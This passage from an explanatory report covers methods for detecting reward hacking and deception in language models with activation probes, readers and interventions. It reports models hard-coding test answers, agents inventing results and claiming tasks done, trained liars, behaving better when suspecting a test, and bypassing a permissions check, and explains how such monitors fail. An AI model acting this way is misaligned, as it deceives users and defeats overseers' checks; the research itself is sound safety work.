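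The flags also become less reliable as training succeeds. If the hacking rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, the same probe flags 18 hacks and about 100 honest rollouts, so only 15% of its flags are correct. Most of the penalty then falls on honest rollouts, even though the probe is no worse than before. At the 79% hacking rate in *Steering RL Training*, more than 99% of its flags would be correct. A developer who starts with a frequent hack should expect to raise the threshold, reduce the penalty or stop using the probe as the hack becomes rare.

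### Other ways to read activations

A probe can find only the property that its examples illustrate. Researchers have built other tools for reading activations, some of which need no labelled examples of the behaviour. They differ in what they produce and what they cost:

| Reader | What it produces | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A score for one property | Labelled examples, then one weighted sum per reading |
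| Concept direction | A score for one concept | Contrasting pairs of texts, then one product per reading |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | Strengths of many learned features | Training the autoencoder and working out what its features mean |
| Activation oracle | A written answer to a question | Fine-tuning a language model, then generating an answer per reading |
| Natural-language autoencoder | A written description | Training two language models, then generating about 500 tokens per activation |

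A concept direction, such as Wu and Tang's for shortcuts, is the simplest reader to build. But it averages the differences within pairs of texts, so it also includes anything else that differs consistently within them. If every shortcut sentence were also slightly shorter than its partner, the direction would partly measure length. Unlike averaging, logistic regression can learn to give less weight to a difference that doesn't help separate the examples.

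A concept also doesn't necessarily lie along the direction in which activations vary most. When Kumar let a probe use only that direction, its AUC was between 61 and 80, depending on the model. With the five directions of greatest variation, it was between 91 and 99. This shows that a developer can't find the useful direction just by looking for the one with the most variation. Kumar's claim that it proves deception has no single direction seems too strong, because an ordinary logistic regression also scores activations along one direction, w, and Kumar's had AUCs of 99.8 or more on the same data.

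A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of directions, called features, and approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. The developer doesn't have to decide in advance what to look for, but someone has to work out what each feature represents, usually from the texts that activate it most. The list may also lack the concept the developer needs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried this method on a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in reward models. They found features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected those habits, exploiting a reward model.

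#### Readers that answer in words

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to accept activations as part of a prompt and answer questions about them. The method adds a rescaled activation vector to the fine-tuned model's own activations at a placeholder token, and the rest of the prompt contains a question, such as whether a statement is true. Training took 10 hours on one H100 chip for a model with 8 billion parameters, and 90 hours on a newer H200 for one with 70 billion. Once the model is trained, a developer can ask about a new property without collecting examples of it.

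The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time in models that other researchers had trained to hide it, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. That would be useful to an auditor who can check each guess, but a reward based on these answers would be mostly noise because about four in five are wrong.

Oracles do worse on more ordinary tasks. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a March 2026 study, found that 49.4% of their answers about a model's reasoning were too vague to be useful. Other answers were invented. For example, when a model was working out how to arrange plates around a table, the oracle's answer was that the model was considering the letters in "BANANA". The study also tested whether oracles could detect when a model had changed its answer to please the user. Given the whole reply, the oracle had an AUC of 60. A probe on the same activations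 had an AUC of 77, though the researchers scored it on its own training data, so the real figure is probably lower.

An oracle may answer correctly just by reconstructing the text, because activations contain a lot of information about nearby words. To test for this, the same study gave a model puzzles with a necessary fact missing, then inserted short passages from its reasoning about the complete versions. The oracle then read activations over identical words when the puzzle was complete and when it wasn't. It gave the same verdict on whether information was missing in 53 of 54 cases. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes improvements to oracle training, including better example conversations, text written by the model itself and activations from several layers at once.

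A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation vector in words without needing a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one copy of a model to write the description and another to rebuild the vector from the description alone. If h is the original vector and ĥ the rebuilt one, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖², so the description has to carry the information in h. The trained systems accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations. Their descriptions usually get the theme right but often get details wrong. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

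These systems require too much compute to be practical as a routine training signal. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or about 576 chip-hours. Each reading then requires generating about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 1,000-token program would take about 500,000. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this infeasible for every token of a production training run, whereas probes and sparse-autoencoder features might scale.

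A developer would also need a second model to turn a written description into a number, and that model would make its own mistakes. A probe is usually the better choice for a score needed for every rollout. Readers that produce written descriptions can help earlier, by suggesting a property that nobody had thought to build a probe for.

### How well probes work on new data

Developers build probes on one set of examples and use them on another, and a probe's score on the first set is a poor guide to how well it works on the second. The policy also changes during training, so the new data will differ from the old in ways the developer may not foresee.

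A change in writing style alone can make probes much less accurate. Kumar asked the Gemma models to give honest and deceptive answers in eight styles, including pirate, robotic and sarcastic. The probes were trained only on plain answers, on which they were almost perfect. Across the eight styles, their average AUC was 65 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 76 at 4 billion, 61 at 12 billion and 49, or chance, at 27 billion. Kumar's explanation is that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which changes their activations more.

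Kumar then added answers in four of the styles to the training examples and tested the probes on the other four. On these unseen styles, the average AUC rose from 91.6 to 97.9 in the 4-billion-parameter model and from 92.1 to 98.3 in the 27-billion-parameter model. Kumar concludes that the larger models' poor results were due entirely to narrow training data.

The choice of layer seems to have mattered more than the varied examples. In the second experiment, Kumar used the 34th layer instead of the 27th, and the probe trained only on plain answers had an AUC of 92.1 in the largest model, compared with 49 in the first experiment. Adding varied examples then removed most of the remaining error. Both layers looked almost perfect on plain answers, so a developer should choose the layer using validation data that varies in style.

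Probes have more trouble detecting deceptive answers that contradict the model's own estimated beliefs. When Kumar applied the probe trained on instructed false answers to this kind of deception in the 27-billion-parameter model, its AUC was 15, so it usually gave the honest answers higher deception scores. A developer who used the probe as a penalty on such answers would be training the model to deceive.

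Goyal and colleagues found a smaller but still serious drop in the performance of lie detectors for four other language models. The detectors' average AUC was 99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 67 on new kinds, such as a model denying that it knew something when a user had stated a harmful purpose. Training on more examples of the original kind usually made the detectors slightly worse on the new ones. Developers should therefore collect examples of different kinds of misbehaviour before collecting more of the same kind.

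#### Lies learned in training

Cooney and colleagues came closest to the situation a developer faces, because they tested probes on models that had learned to lie through training. They produced 13 such models from two versions of Qwen. One used feminine grammar when it translated the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Its written reasoning showed that it believed the user was a woman.

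They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly. Random guessing scores 50%. Their version of the Goldowsky-Dill probe fell from 85% on models instructed to lie to 52% on the trained ones. The probe that uses a question about whether the model lied fell from 81% to 65%. The researchers had fitted new probes to each trained model, so using old probes on changed models wasn't the only cause of the drops.

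Part of the problem was the threshold. The Goldowsky-Dill probe still had an AUC of 75 on the trained models, so it usually scored lies higher than honest answers. But a threshold based on ordinary replies separated the two poorly, and the flags were close to useless. Training on the score itself might keep some of the information that the flags lose.

Cooney and colleagues also ran a counterfactual test to find out whether the training or the type of lie caused the probes' poor results. They instructed the untrained models to hide what they knew about the user's gender. The Goldowsky-Dill probe did badly here too, so it had trouble with this type of lie whether the model was trained or instructed to tell it. The question-based probe scored 85%, which suggests that the training had made the lie harder for it to detect. Nobody had trained these models against a probe, so a developer should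 expect a probe to need retesting even after training that never used it.

Cooney and colleagues found that, across 31 models from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all of the detectors they tried tended to work better on more capable models. However, they measured this only for instructed lies, which are easier to detect.

### Does the probe beat reading the output?

A probe can be accurate but unnecessary, and the small arithmetic model described earlier is the clearest case. A probe detected the model's cheating with an AUC of 99.8, but a program that checked whether the answer matched the number planted in the prompt was right every time. The size of the answer alone gave an AUC of 98, because the wrong answers that earned a reward tended to be larger than the right ones.

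An early warning would have been more valuable, but just before the model began to write, the probe's AUC was 56.5, close to chance. The experimenter then tried to produce a less obvious hack by rewarding only answers that showed several lines of working. The model solved the problems honestly instead of learning to fake the working, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. The experiment used one very small model, trained once for each condition, so a larger model might well find a subtler way to cheat.

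The comparison is informative only if the text check is good. Kumar compared the deception probes with a classifier that counted words and found that the probes did much better. But the word counter did worse than chance in the two largest models, so beating it doesn't show that a competent reader would have missed the lies.

Goyal and colleagues used a stronger baseline. With 3,000 examples, their detectors had an average AUC of 90 without activations and 98 with activations from one layer. With one layer, the detectors needed only 100 examples to reach 92. Compared with the reply text alone, access to all the sampled layers added 21 points in Mistral but only 8 in Gemma.

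These figures probably overstate what a probe would add in practice. The text detector was a small network that worked from word counts, and a capable language model reading the same replies might have done better. The text detector also didn't see the instruction to lie, which was in the prompt when the model produced its activations. Some of the probe's advantage may come from detecting that instruction, as it did in Kumar's experiment.

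In Cooney and colleagues' tests on models trained to lie, a language model that read the written reasoning and the answer had a balanced accuracy of 82%, compared with 65% for the best probe. The comparison favours the language model, because the researchers had used the same reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs and had removed responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of them. Even so, the result gives a developer little reason to prefer a probe when the model's reasoning is readable.

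A developer can measure what a probe adds by running it and the best available text check on the same held-out rollouts, with both set to the same false positive rate, and counting the hacks that only the probe catches. If the probe catches 180 of 200 hacks and the text check catches 178 of those 180, the probe adds only two. A probe that catches only 60 hacks adds far more if the text check misses 40 of them.

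A probe that catches nothing new can also be worth using because it saves money. Once a model has produced its activations, computing a weighted sum of them takes almost no extra compute, whereas a language model acting as reviewer has to read every rollout. Developers can use the probe's score to choose which rollouts the reviewer reads, without adding that score to the reward. The choice still affects training if the reviewer's verdict does.

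## Testing causes by changing the prompt or the activations

A probe that catches hacks a text check misses may still be detecting something that only correlates with hard-coding. To find out whether the property it detects affects the model's behavior, a researcher has to change that property, through the prompt or the activations, and see whether the model behaves differently.

### How large is the effect?

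The effect of a change is the rate of the behaviour after it minus the rate before it. Suppose the coding model hard-codes 18 of 30 programs when it can see the tests, and 9 of 30 after a researcher edits the prompt. The rate falls from 60% to 30%, so the effect is −30 percentage points.

Thirty samples give only a rough estimate of each rate. The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary if the researcher repeated the whole experiment:

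SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of samples. With these figures the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/30 + 0.3 × 0.7/30), or about 0.12. The difference is about 2.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 2% of the time. So the edit very probably lowers the rate, but the reduction might be anywhere from about 6 to 54 percentage points.

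Detecting smaller effects takes many more samples. When the rates are near 50%, 30 samples on each side can distinguish a difference from noise only if it exceeds about 25 percentage points. A 10-point effect takes about 200 samples on each side to reach two standard errors, and the experiment would still miss it about half the time.

Researchers usually test more than one edit, which raises the chance of a false positive. If they test ten edits that have no effect, using a 5% significance threshold, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. They can lower the threshold for each edit (0.5% brings the overall probability back to about 5%) or retest the most promising edit on new samples. Retesting also gives a fairer estimate of the edit's effect, because chance probably inflated the best of the ten results a little.

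A researcher also can't learn much about other tasks from thirty attempts at the prime-number task. To find out whether visible tests cause hard-coding in general, the researcher has to measure the effect on many tasks and see how much it varies between them. If the tasks differ a lot, three hundred attempts at ten tasks are much closer to ten independent observations than to three hundred.

### Changing the prompt

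Editing the prompt requires no access to the model's internals, so it is usually the easiest test to run. Finding the right edit is harder. Hiding the tests is an obvious way to check whether a model is hard-coding answers to them, but plenty of odd behaviour has no obvious cause. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system that automates the search for edits.

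CHIVE samples 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. A language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses, picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time, and writes a yes-or-no question for recognising that behaviour in a single response. The question stays fixed so that nobody can redefine the behaviour to suit a result. An agent then proposes causes and tests them with 5 to 15 edits, sampling new responses after each edit and counting how many show the behaviour. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. The investigation costs about $2 in fees for the investigating models.

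In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Given 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, because it adds the second value to a random number below the first. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, for instance as 2 to 9. When the agent changed only the parameter names, to a and b, Gemma made the error in 1 of 30. By the formula above, the difference is almost 12 standard errors, too large to be plausibly explained by luck even if the agent tried ten or fifteen edits.

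The experiment shows that the names matter, but the agent's account of why they matter is still a guess. Karvonen and colleagues therefore used the measured outcomes, not the explanations, as ground truth. They also checked the edits. About 10% didn't reproduce when another agent made the same edit from scratch, and a similar share had accidentally changed more than one thing.

#### Predicting the outcome from activations

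Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test activation readers. If a reader reveals why a model did something, it should help predict what would have prevented that behaviour. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 points. In some runs, Claude could also consult an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times.

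None of the three readers helped. On 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma, Opus had an AUC of 81.4 with the transcript alone and between 80.8 and 81.2 with a reader. GPT-5.5 did not improve either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with the natural-language autoencoder: its AUC fell from 79.3 to 65.4.

The readers' outputs nearly always mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. The natural-language autoencoder's outputs stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

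The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes misled the predictor. In one transcript, a user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a famous streamer's channel, because it had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. When it had only the transcript, the predictor had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

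Karvonen and colleagues regard the test as a proxy for the real use of these tools. Anyone who can sample from a model can run the edit, but developers most want a reader for questions that no simple edit can answer. The predictors couldn't intervene on the model, since that would have amounted to running the experiment. Nobody knows how well a perfect reader could have done under that rule. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. A more elaborate behaviour, such as fooling a grader, might have a clearer representation for a reader to find.

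The result doesn't show that a probe for hard-coding is useless, because no probes were tested. A probe only has to detect the behaviour, which it can do without revealing the cause. But the result does count against using a reader's description instead of an experiment.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in the blog version of *Would This Change Your Answer?*, apply this to Anthropic's system cards, which often report what a model seemed to believe. One card reported that a model had viewed its bypass of a permissions check as legitimate. That is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check without that belief, and reading its activations gives limited evidence of that. They recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive until someone tests them with an intervention. They add that most of these case studies don't include what a careful reader would have concluded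 from the transcript alone.

Karvonen and colleagues also question a common defence of activation readers, that they give researchers hypotheses to test. They took four cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had led its developers to a cause, and asked two older Claude models to guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. In every case, the right cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the guessing easier. Even so, developers should at least ask a language model for hypotheses before using a reader. Karvonen and colleagues still see a use for readers in scanning large numbers of transcripts for anything odd.

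#### Teaching a model to predict its own behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues also used the outcomes as training data. They showed Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B each model's own transcripts, and trained each to answer yes or no to whether a given edit would change what it had done. They then tested the models on a kind of question that was not in the training data, in which a user asks who is in the wrong in a personal dispute and adds an opinion. The model has to judge whether it would have answered differently without the opinion.

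Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. Afterwards it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer and in 9% of those where it hadn't. Opus 4.8, reading the same transcripts, answered yes in 67% and 12%. The larger Qwen model never answered yes before training, and afterwards it did so in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer. Its probabilities separated the cases better than its yes-or-no answers did, so it had the same kind of threshold problem as the deception probes that Cooney and colleagues tested. On new CHIVE investigations, both trained models scored within 3 AUC points of Opus.

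To test whether the better predictions came from models looking inside themselves, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and on data about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so the training had apparently taught them facts about a model's behaviour that any reader could have learned. Training models to write free-form explanations worked less well. On new investigations, the explanations helped weak models predict the outcomes but misled strong models, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

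*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the opposite result on self-knowledge. It describes training Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own conduct in a separate role called the observer. Some of the training questions were counterfactuals made with CHIVE's method. The observer averaged an AUC of 90.7 across tests for lying, flattery, reward hacking and similar behaviour. Two larger models trained on the same data about Qwen averaged 68.4 and 64.7, and the paper attributes much of the gap to the observer sharing Qwen's weights.

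This comparison is weaker than the one between Qwen3-8B and Llama. Another outside model, with no special training, had an AUC of 82.8 just from reading the transcripts, so the two trained outsiders may have been bad at the task. The reward-hacking test also contained only 40 transcripts. It is still unclear whether a model has useful private knowledge of what causes its own behavior. When a prompt edit can settle the question, running the edit is more reliable than asking the model.

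### Changing the activations

Editing the prompt can show that visible tests cause hard-coding, but not whether the feature a probe reads contributes to it. To test that, researchers keep the prompt fixed and change the activations while the model runs. The three common procedures for doing this all need controls, because almost any large disturbance will change what a model does.

#### Removal

The researcher takes a direction d of length 1, such as a shortcut direction or a probe's rescaled weights, and subtracts the part of each activation vector h that lies along it:

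h′ = h − (h · d) d

The model then writes 30 programs with this change applied at a chosen layer, and the researcher compares the hard-coding rate with the normal one. A lower rate suggests that the model needed the feature to hard-code.

Removing the direction d sets h · d to 0, which may not be a neutral value. If h · d averages 5 for honest programs and 8 for hard-coded ones, neither kind of program produces 0. Setting it to 5 is a better test, because it shows what the model does when its activations along d match the average for honest programs.

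One control is to subtract from the activations a random vector as long as the one that the real test subtracts, and to repeat this with several random vectors. Removing a random direction with the same formula as the real test isn't enough. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, a typical random direction contains only about 1.4% of a vector's length, so removing it changes almost nothing and makes the real removal look special by comparison.

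The other control is an unrelated task, in this case programming problems that offer no chance to cheat. If the model also gets worse at these, it may have stopped hard-coding because it can no longer write any working code.

#### Replacement

In replacement, often called activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether the tests are visible. They record the activations from the run without visible tests and insert them at the matching points of the run with visible tests. If the model then hard-codes less often, the inserted activations carry something that affects this behavior. The researcher can locate it more precisely by replacing only the activations at one layer or a few tokens, or only their component along d.

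The random-direction control also works here. Another useful control is to insert activations from a different prompt that still shows the tests but differs in an irrelevant way, such as a variable name. This should leave the hard-coding rate roughly unchanged. Making the replacement on ordinary tasks without tests shows whether it harms performance more broadly.

The model's responses to the original and changed prompts soon diverge, so their tokens no longer match up. *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by feeding the model the same finished response after each prompt and comparing its next-token probabilities at each position. Because the response is identical, any difference must come from the prompt. This comparison can reveal an influence too small to change the words the model chose.

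One experiment used stories about personal disputes, with and without a suggestion that the author was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered the accuracy of a DeepSeek model from 72.3% to 62.5% and that of a Gemma model from 76.2% to 72.6%. Yet the models openly acknowledged the suggestion in only 113 of 500 DeepSeek responses and 4 of 500 Gemma responses. Much of the suggestion's influence passed through the activations at the question and at filler tokens such as spaces, line breaks and punctuation. A developer who fits a probe only to the suspicious-looking words of a response could therefore be reading the wrong tokens.

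Im and colleagues also found that closely matching activations does not necessarily reproduce behaviour. They trained a small module to edit the activations so that a run with one prompt would resemble a run with the other. In the DeepSeek model, the module recovered 20.4% of the difference in next-word probabilities when trained to match the activations, compared with 47.8% when trained to match the probabilities directly.

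#### Steering

Steering adds a chosen amount of a direction:

h′ = h + αd

The researcher tries several positive and negative values of α. If the direction represents a tendency to take shortcuts, hard-coding should rise steadily as α grows with one sign and fall with the other. Random directions of the same length should affect hard-coding much less, and the model should still answer unrelated questions sensibly.

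Removing a feature tests whether the model's behaviour depends on it, while steering tests whether adding more of the feature is enough to change the behaviour. Steering along a direction can change behaviour even if the model never normally uses that direction. For example, steering a model strongly towards text about cheating may make it cheat, regardless of what caused it to hard-code before.

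### Two tests of causes in 2026

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, tested whether they could stop an agent from deceiving its user before the deception became visible. They gave Qwen3-14B tasks that it could not complete properly, for example because a tool was broken or a file was missing. Nobody told it to lie, but in some runs it guessed, or invented a file, and presented the task as done. In other runs it reported the problem.

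For each run, the researchers found the first step that revealed the outcome and used only activations from before it. A detector could distinguish runs that would turn out honest from those that would turn out deceptive with an AUC of 89.4. It did about as well, at 90.4, when they also excluded the seven steps before the revealing step. When they instead used activations from the start of each run, the detectors were near chance after one step and had an average AUC of 80 after ten.

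They then ran 500 test cases, half of which had ended in deception without steering. Whenever the detector flagged a run, they steered the model at every layer along the average difference between honest and deceptive activations. Of the 216 deceptive runs that the detector flagged, 121 became honest. It also wrongly flagged 48 honest runs, 35 of which stayed honest. Over the whole test set, the share of honest runs rose from 50% to 71.6%.

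The other 13 honest runs became deceptive, although the steering was meant to make them more honest. This suggests that some of the changes came from disturbing the model, regardless of the steering direction. If disturbance alone also flipped deceptive runs at the same rate (13 in 48), it would account for about 58 of the 121 successes. That estimate is probably too high, because the 48 honest runs already resembled deceptive ones and may have been easy to flip. Li and colleagues report no random-direction control, which would have shown how much of the effect depends on the direction. They tested one model and acknowledge that isolating the cause needs more targeted interventions.

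Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) ran better controls on a question closer to hard-coding in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests that contained three loopholes. By the end of training, about 65% of the model's programs passed those tests but failed a complete set. The researchers looked for three abilities that might explain this: judging whether a program is correct, predicting whether the tests will accept it, and working out how to exploit the difference. They derived a direction for each ability from the model's activations as it assessed finished programs.

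Removing all three hacking directions together lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing a random direction or one built from shuffled labels. The most useful control was a direction for coding success, which represents something the model uses. Removing it reduced hacking by less but cut accuracy on ordinary problems from 61% to 44%. Removing the three hacking directions cut that accuracy only to 59%, so general damage to the model's programming ability can't explain much of the drop in hacking.

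Still, the model produced more ordinary failures instead of simply going back to solving the problems. It also wrote fewer programs that passed the incomplete tests while meeting part of the real specification. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the directions help cause behaviour aimed at the tests, whether or not it amounts to cheating. They don't recommend removing the directions as a fix. Penalising them in training might similarly discourage some honest work.

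### What would the model do if it didn't think it was being tested?

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. If the coding model stops hard-coding only when it thinks someone is checking, every measurement so far in this section could overstate how well it behaves. Testing for this requires keeping the task the same and changing only the model's belief about whether it is being tested, which is much harder than changing only a parameter name.

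Researchers can write matched prompts. For example, they might present the prime-number task once as a bare exercise and once as a request from a colleague inside a realistic software project, with the same specification and three tests. They compare how often the model hard-codes answers and how often it mentions that it may be in a test. If it mentions this about equally often in both versions, the edit failed to change the model's belief about being tested, and equal hard-coding rates don't show how that belief affects hard-coding.

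Suppose mentions of a test fall from 60% to 20% of responses and hard-coding rises from 10% to 18%. If the edit affects hard-coding only through the model's belief that it is being tested, that belief lowers hard-coding by about 8/0.4, or 20 percentage points, in the responses where the edit removed it. This is a strong assumption, because a realistic project also gives the model more code to read and a different idea of what its user wants. A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it, which would make both the 60% and the 20% wrong as measures of the belief.

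The alternative is to keep the prompt and steer against the model's belief that it is being tested. A researcher builds a direction from pairs of prompts that do and don't look like tests, then subtracts it from the activations while the model works. The main advantage over matched prompts is that the task and its tests stay the same. But the direction may include other things, such as general caution or a habit of commenting on the situation, and removing caution could itself increase misbehaviour. Comparisons with random directions and unrelated tasks only partly detect this. Steering against a direction for caution would be a better comparison.

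Anthropic steered against evaluation awareness in two models that it released in late 2025. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, a forum commentary on that model's system card, summarises the results. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the steering increased misaligned behaviour. In Claude Opus 4.5, it made the model mention less often that it was being tested, but had little effect on misaligned behaviour.

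The Sonnet result suggests that some of that model's good behaviour depended on recognising a test. The Opus result has at least two explanations. Opus may behave much the same whether or not it suspects a test, or it may have kept suspecting one without saying so. Anthropic tried to address the second possibility by also steering in tests where the model had not mentioned being tested. Anthropic steered only at the middle layer, and the commentary suggests steering at several layers until the model no longer mentions tests. A reply objects that this might only suppress the remarks, because a larger model can more easily reason about a test without writing it down.

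The two models were also trained differently. Sonnet's training included artificial scenarios that invited serious misbehaviour, much like the ones Anthropic later used to evaluate it. For Opus, Anthropic dropped these and trained on ordinary conversations in which an unethical solution was convenient. The commentary tentatively suggests that Opus therefore relied less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave. That would fit the results, particularly as Opus mentioned being tested about as often as Sonnet did. But the models also differed in many other ways, and nobody has reported a control run that changes only whether the artificial scenarios are included.

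I would not choose between the methods.

 Matched prompts and steering go wrong in different ways, so agreement between them is better evidence than either result alone.

### Comparing the reading with the intervention

A researcher who has both a probe and a way to remove what it reads can compare the two on rollouts that show the behaviour. There are four possible results:

| | Removal changes the behaviour | Removal does not change it |
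|---|---|---|
| **Signal present** | The property probably helps cause the behaviour, if the controls change it much less | The property may be a by-product, or another pathway may replace it |
| **Signal absent** | The intervention is probably changing something the probe doesn't measure | Nothing suggests that this property is involved |

The case for training on a signal is strongest when the signal is present and removing it changes the behaviour. If removing it doesn't change the behaviour, the signal may still be good enough for monitoring, since a by-product that reliably accompanies hard-coding can be used to detect it. But it is a poor training target, because training could remove the by-product and leave the behaviour in place.

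Removal should have little effect when the probe finds no signal. If it changes the behaviour anyway, the probe's threshold may be too high, or zero may be an abnormal value along that direction. The researcher should check both possibilities before drawing conclusions about causes. If the signal is absent and removal does nothing, the developer needs a different signal for those rollouts, even if this one works on others.

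It also helps to check a signal on rollouts without the behaviour. Beigi and colleagues took a model that hacked incomplete tests about 40% of the time and began rewarding it on complete tests instead. Hacking fell to 6% within 20 training steps and later to 3%, but the model could still explain known hacks when asked, about as often as before. When the researchers restored the incomplete tests, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A signal that tracked knowledge of how to hack would have stayed high throughout, so penalising it would mostly have penalised a model that was behaving well.

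### When an intervention misleads

An intervention can put a network into a state it never reaches by itself. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found such states with three common methods, including steering along an average difference. In their simplest illustration, the activations fill a circle of radius r. Combining the horizontal position of one point with the vertical position of another can give a point r√2 from the centre, outside the circle.

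They also show how this can produce a false explanation. A toy network labels an input A if three units sum to more than zero. Two A inputs give the units the values (0.25, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0), and two B inputs give only zeros. In the layer below, the average A activation minus the average B activation is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the B input (0, 0, 1, 0) makes the network answer A, as a researcher would hope. But the three units are now (0, 0, 0.5), so the answer comes from the third unit, which none of the four original inputs activates.

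The researcher would mistake a route the network doesn't use for the way it recognises A. If they move the altered activation to the nearest mixture of real A activations, the sum returns to zero and the effect disappears.

Other effects may appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the toy network, a number from the surrounding context normally has to be above 1 to change the answer to C, but after the intervention 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested only lower values would miss this effect. Similarly, steering that looks harmless on short puzzles could cause problems on long repairs.

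Unnatural activations don't always matter, since the difference may not affect later layers. Grant and colleagues partly address the problem by adding a penalty when they learn which part of the activations to replace. The penalty grows with the distance between the altered activation and the average of real activations that should represent the same thing. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without reducing the intervention's accuracy. In a synthetic task, a measure of the distance between altered and natural activations fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and the interventions worked better on new classes.

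To use this method, the researcher must know which real activations should represent the same thing, which is easy in a toy task and difficult for a concept like hard-coding. Grant and colleagues say that the method reduces but does not eliminate the risk of hidden routes. A simpler precaution for steering is to measure the range of h · d in ordinary rollouts and keep the altered value within it. An effect that appears only at several times the normal value is weak evidence about what the model normally does.

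Backup pathways cause the opposite mistake. Suppose the coding model can recognise the expected answers through either of two pathways, and either is enough to make it hard-code them 60% of the time. Removing either one alone leaves the rate at 60%, so a researcher who tests them separately would conclude that neither matters. Removing both would lower the rate, showing that they do matter. A later layer can also rebuild a feature that was removed earlier, so it's worth running probes at the later layers to check that it is gone.

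The model may also detect the change and react to it. An edited prompt might look contrived, and an altered activation might make the model's own reasoning seem unusual to it. If the model then becomes more careful, hard-coding will fall even though the feature was not causing it. Random directions control for reactions to disturbance in general, but not to a particular concept. The researcher can check the responses for remarks that something is odd, and apply the same change to tasks that offer no way to cheat. If the model becomes more hesitant on those tasks too, the fall in hard-coding may be part of the same reaction.

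## Using the signal to label training data

A developer who trusts a signal enough to train with it can start by using it to select which examples a careful reviewer checks. The model learns from the reviewer's labels and never receives the signal's score.

Using the signal to label training data puts less pressure on it than a penalty would, but unflagged examples still go to a cheaper, less careful reviewer, who may reward misbehaviour the signal missed. Cundy and Gleave tested whether models learn to exploit this weakness by lying.

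### Labels from a lie detector and two reviewers

The researchers built a dataset of 65,000 simulated conversations. In each one, the model has some background facts, including a sensitive one, and a user asks about them. For example, an app has recommended age-inappropriate content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. Each conversation comes with one truthful answer and one that contradicts the facts.

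Cundy and Gleave fitted the detector and set its threshold on 5% of the conversations, kept another 5% for testing, and had simulated reviewers label the remaining 90%. The reviewers' values were the ones given earlier: 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. The chance that they preferred the truthful answer in a pair was

P(truth preferred) = exp(R_truth) / (exp(R_truth) + exp(R_lie))

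With these values, reviewers prefer an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time. The paper puts the figure for a detected lie at about 5%, but its formula gives exp(−1) / (exp(1) + exp(−1)), which is 12%. The paper may have compared the detected lie with an undetected lie instead of with the truth, since the 3-point gap between the two lies would give about 5%. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, uses the same rewards and formula and gives 12%. The mistake is probably only in the text, but the correct figure means that even a perfect detector would leave 12% of the labels favouring a lie.

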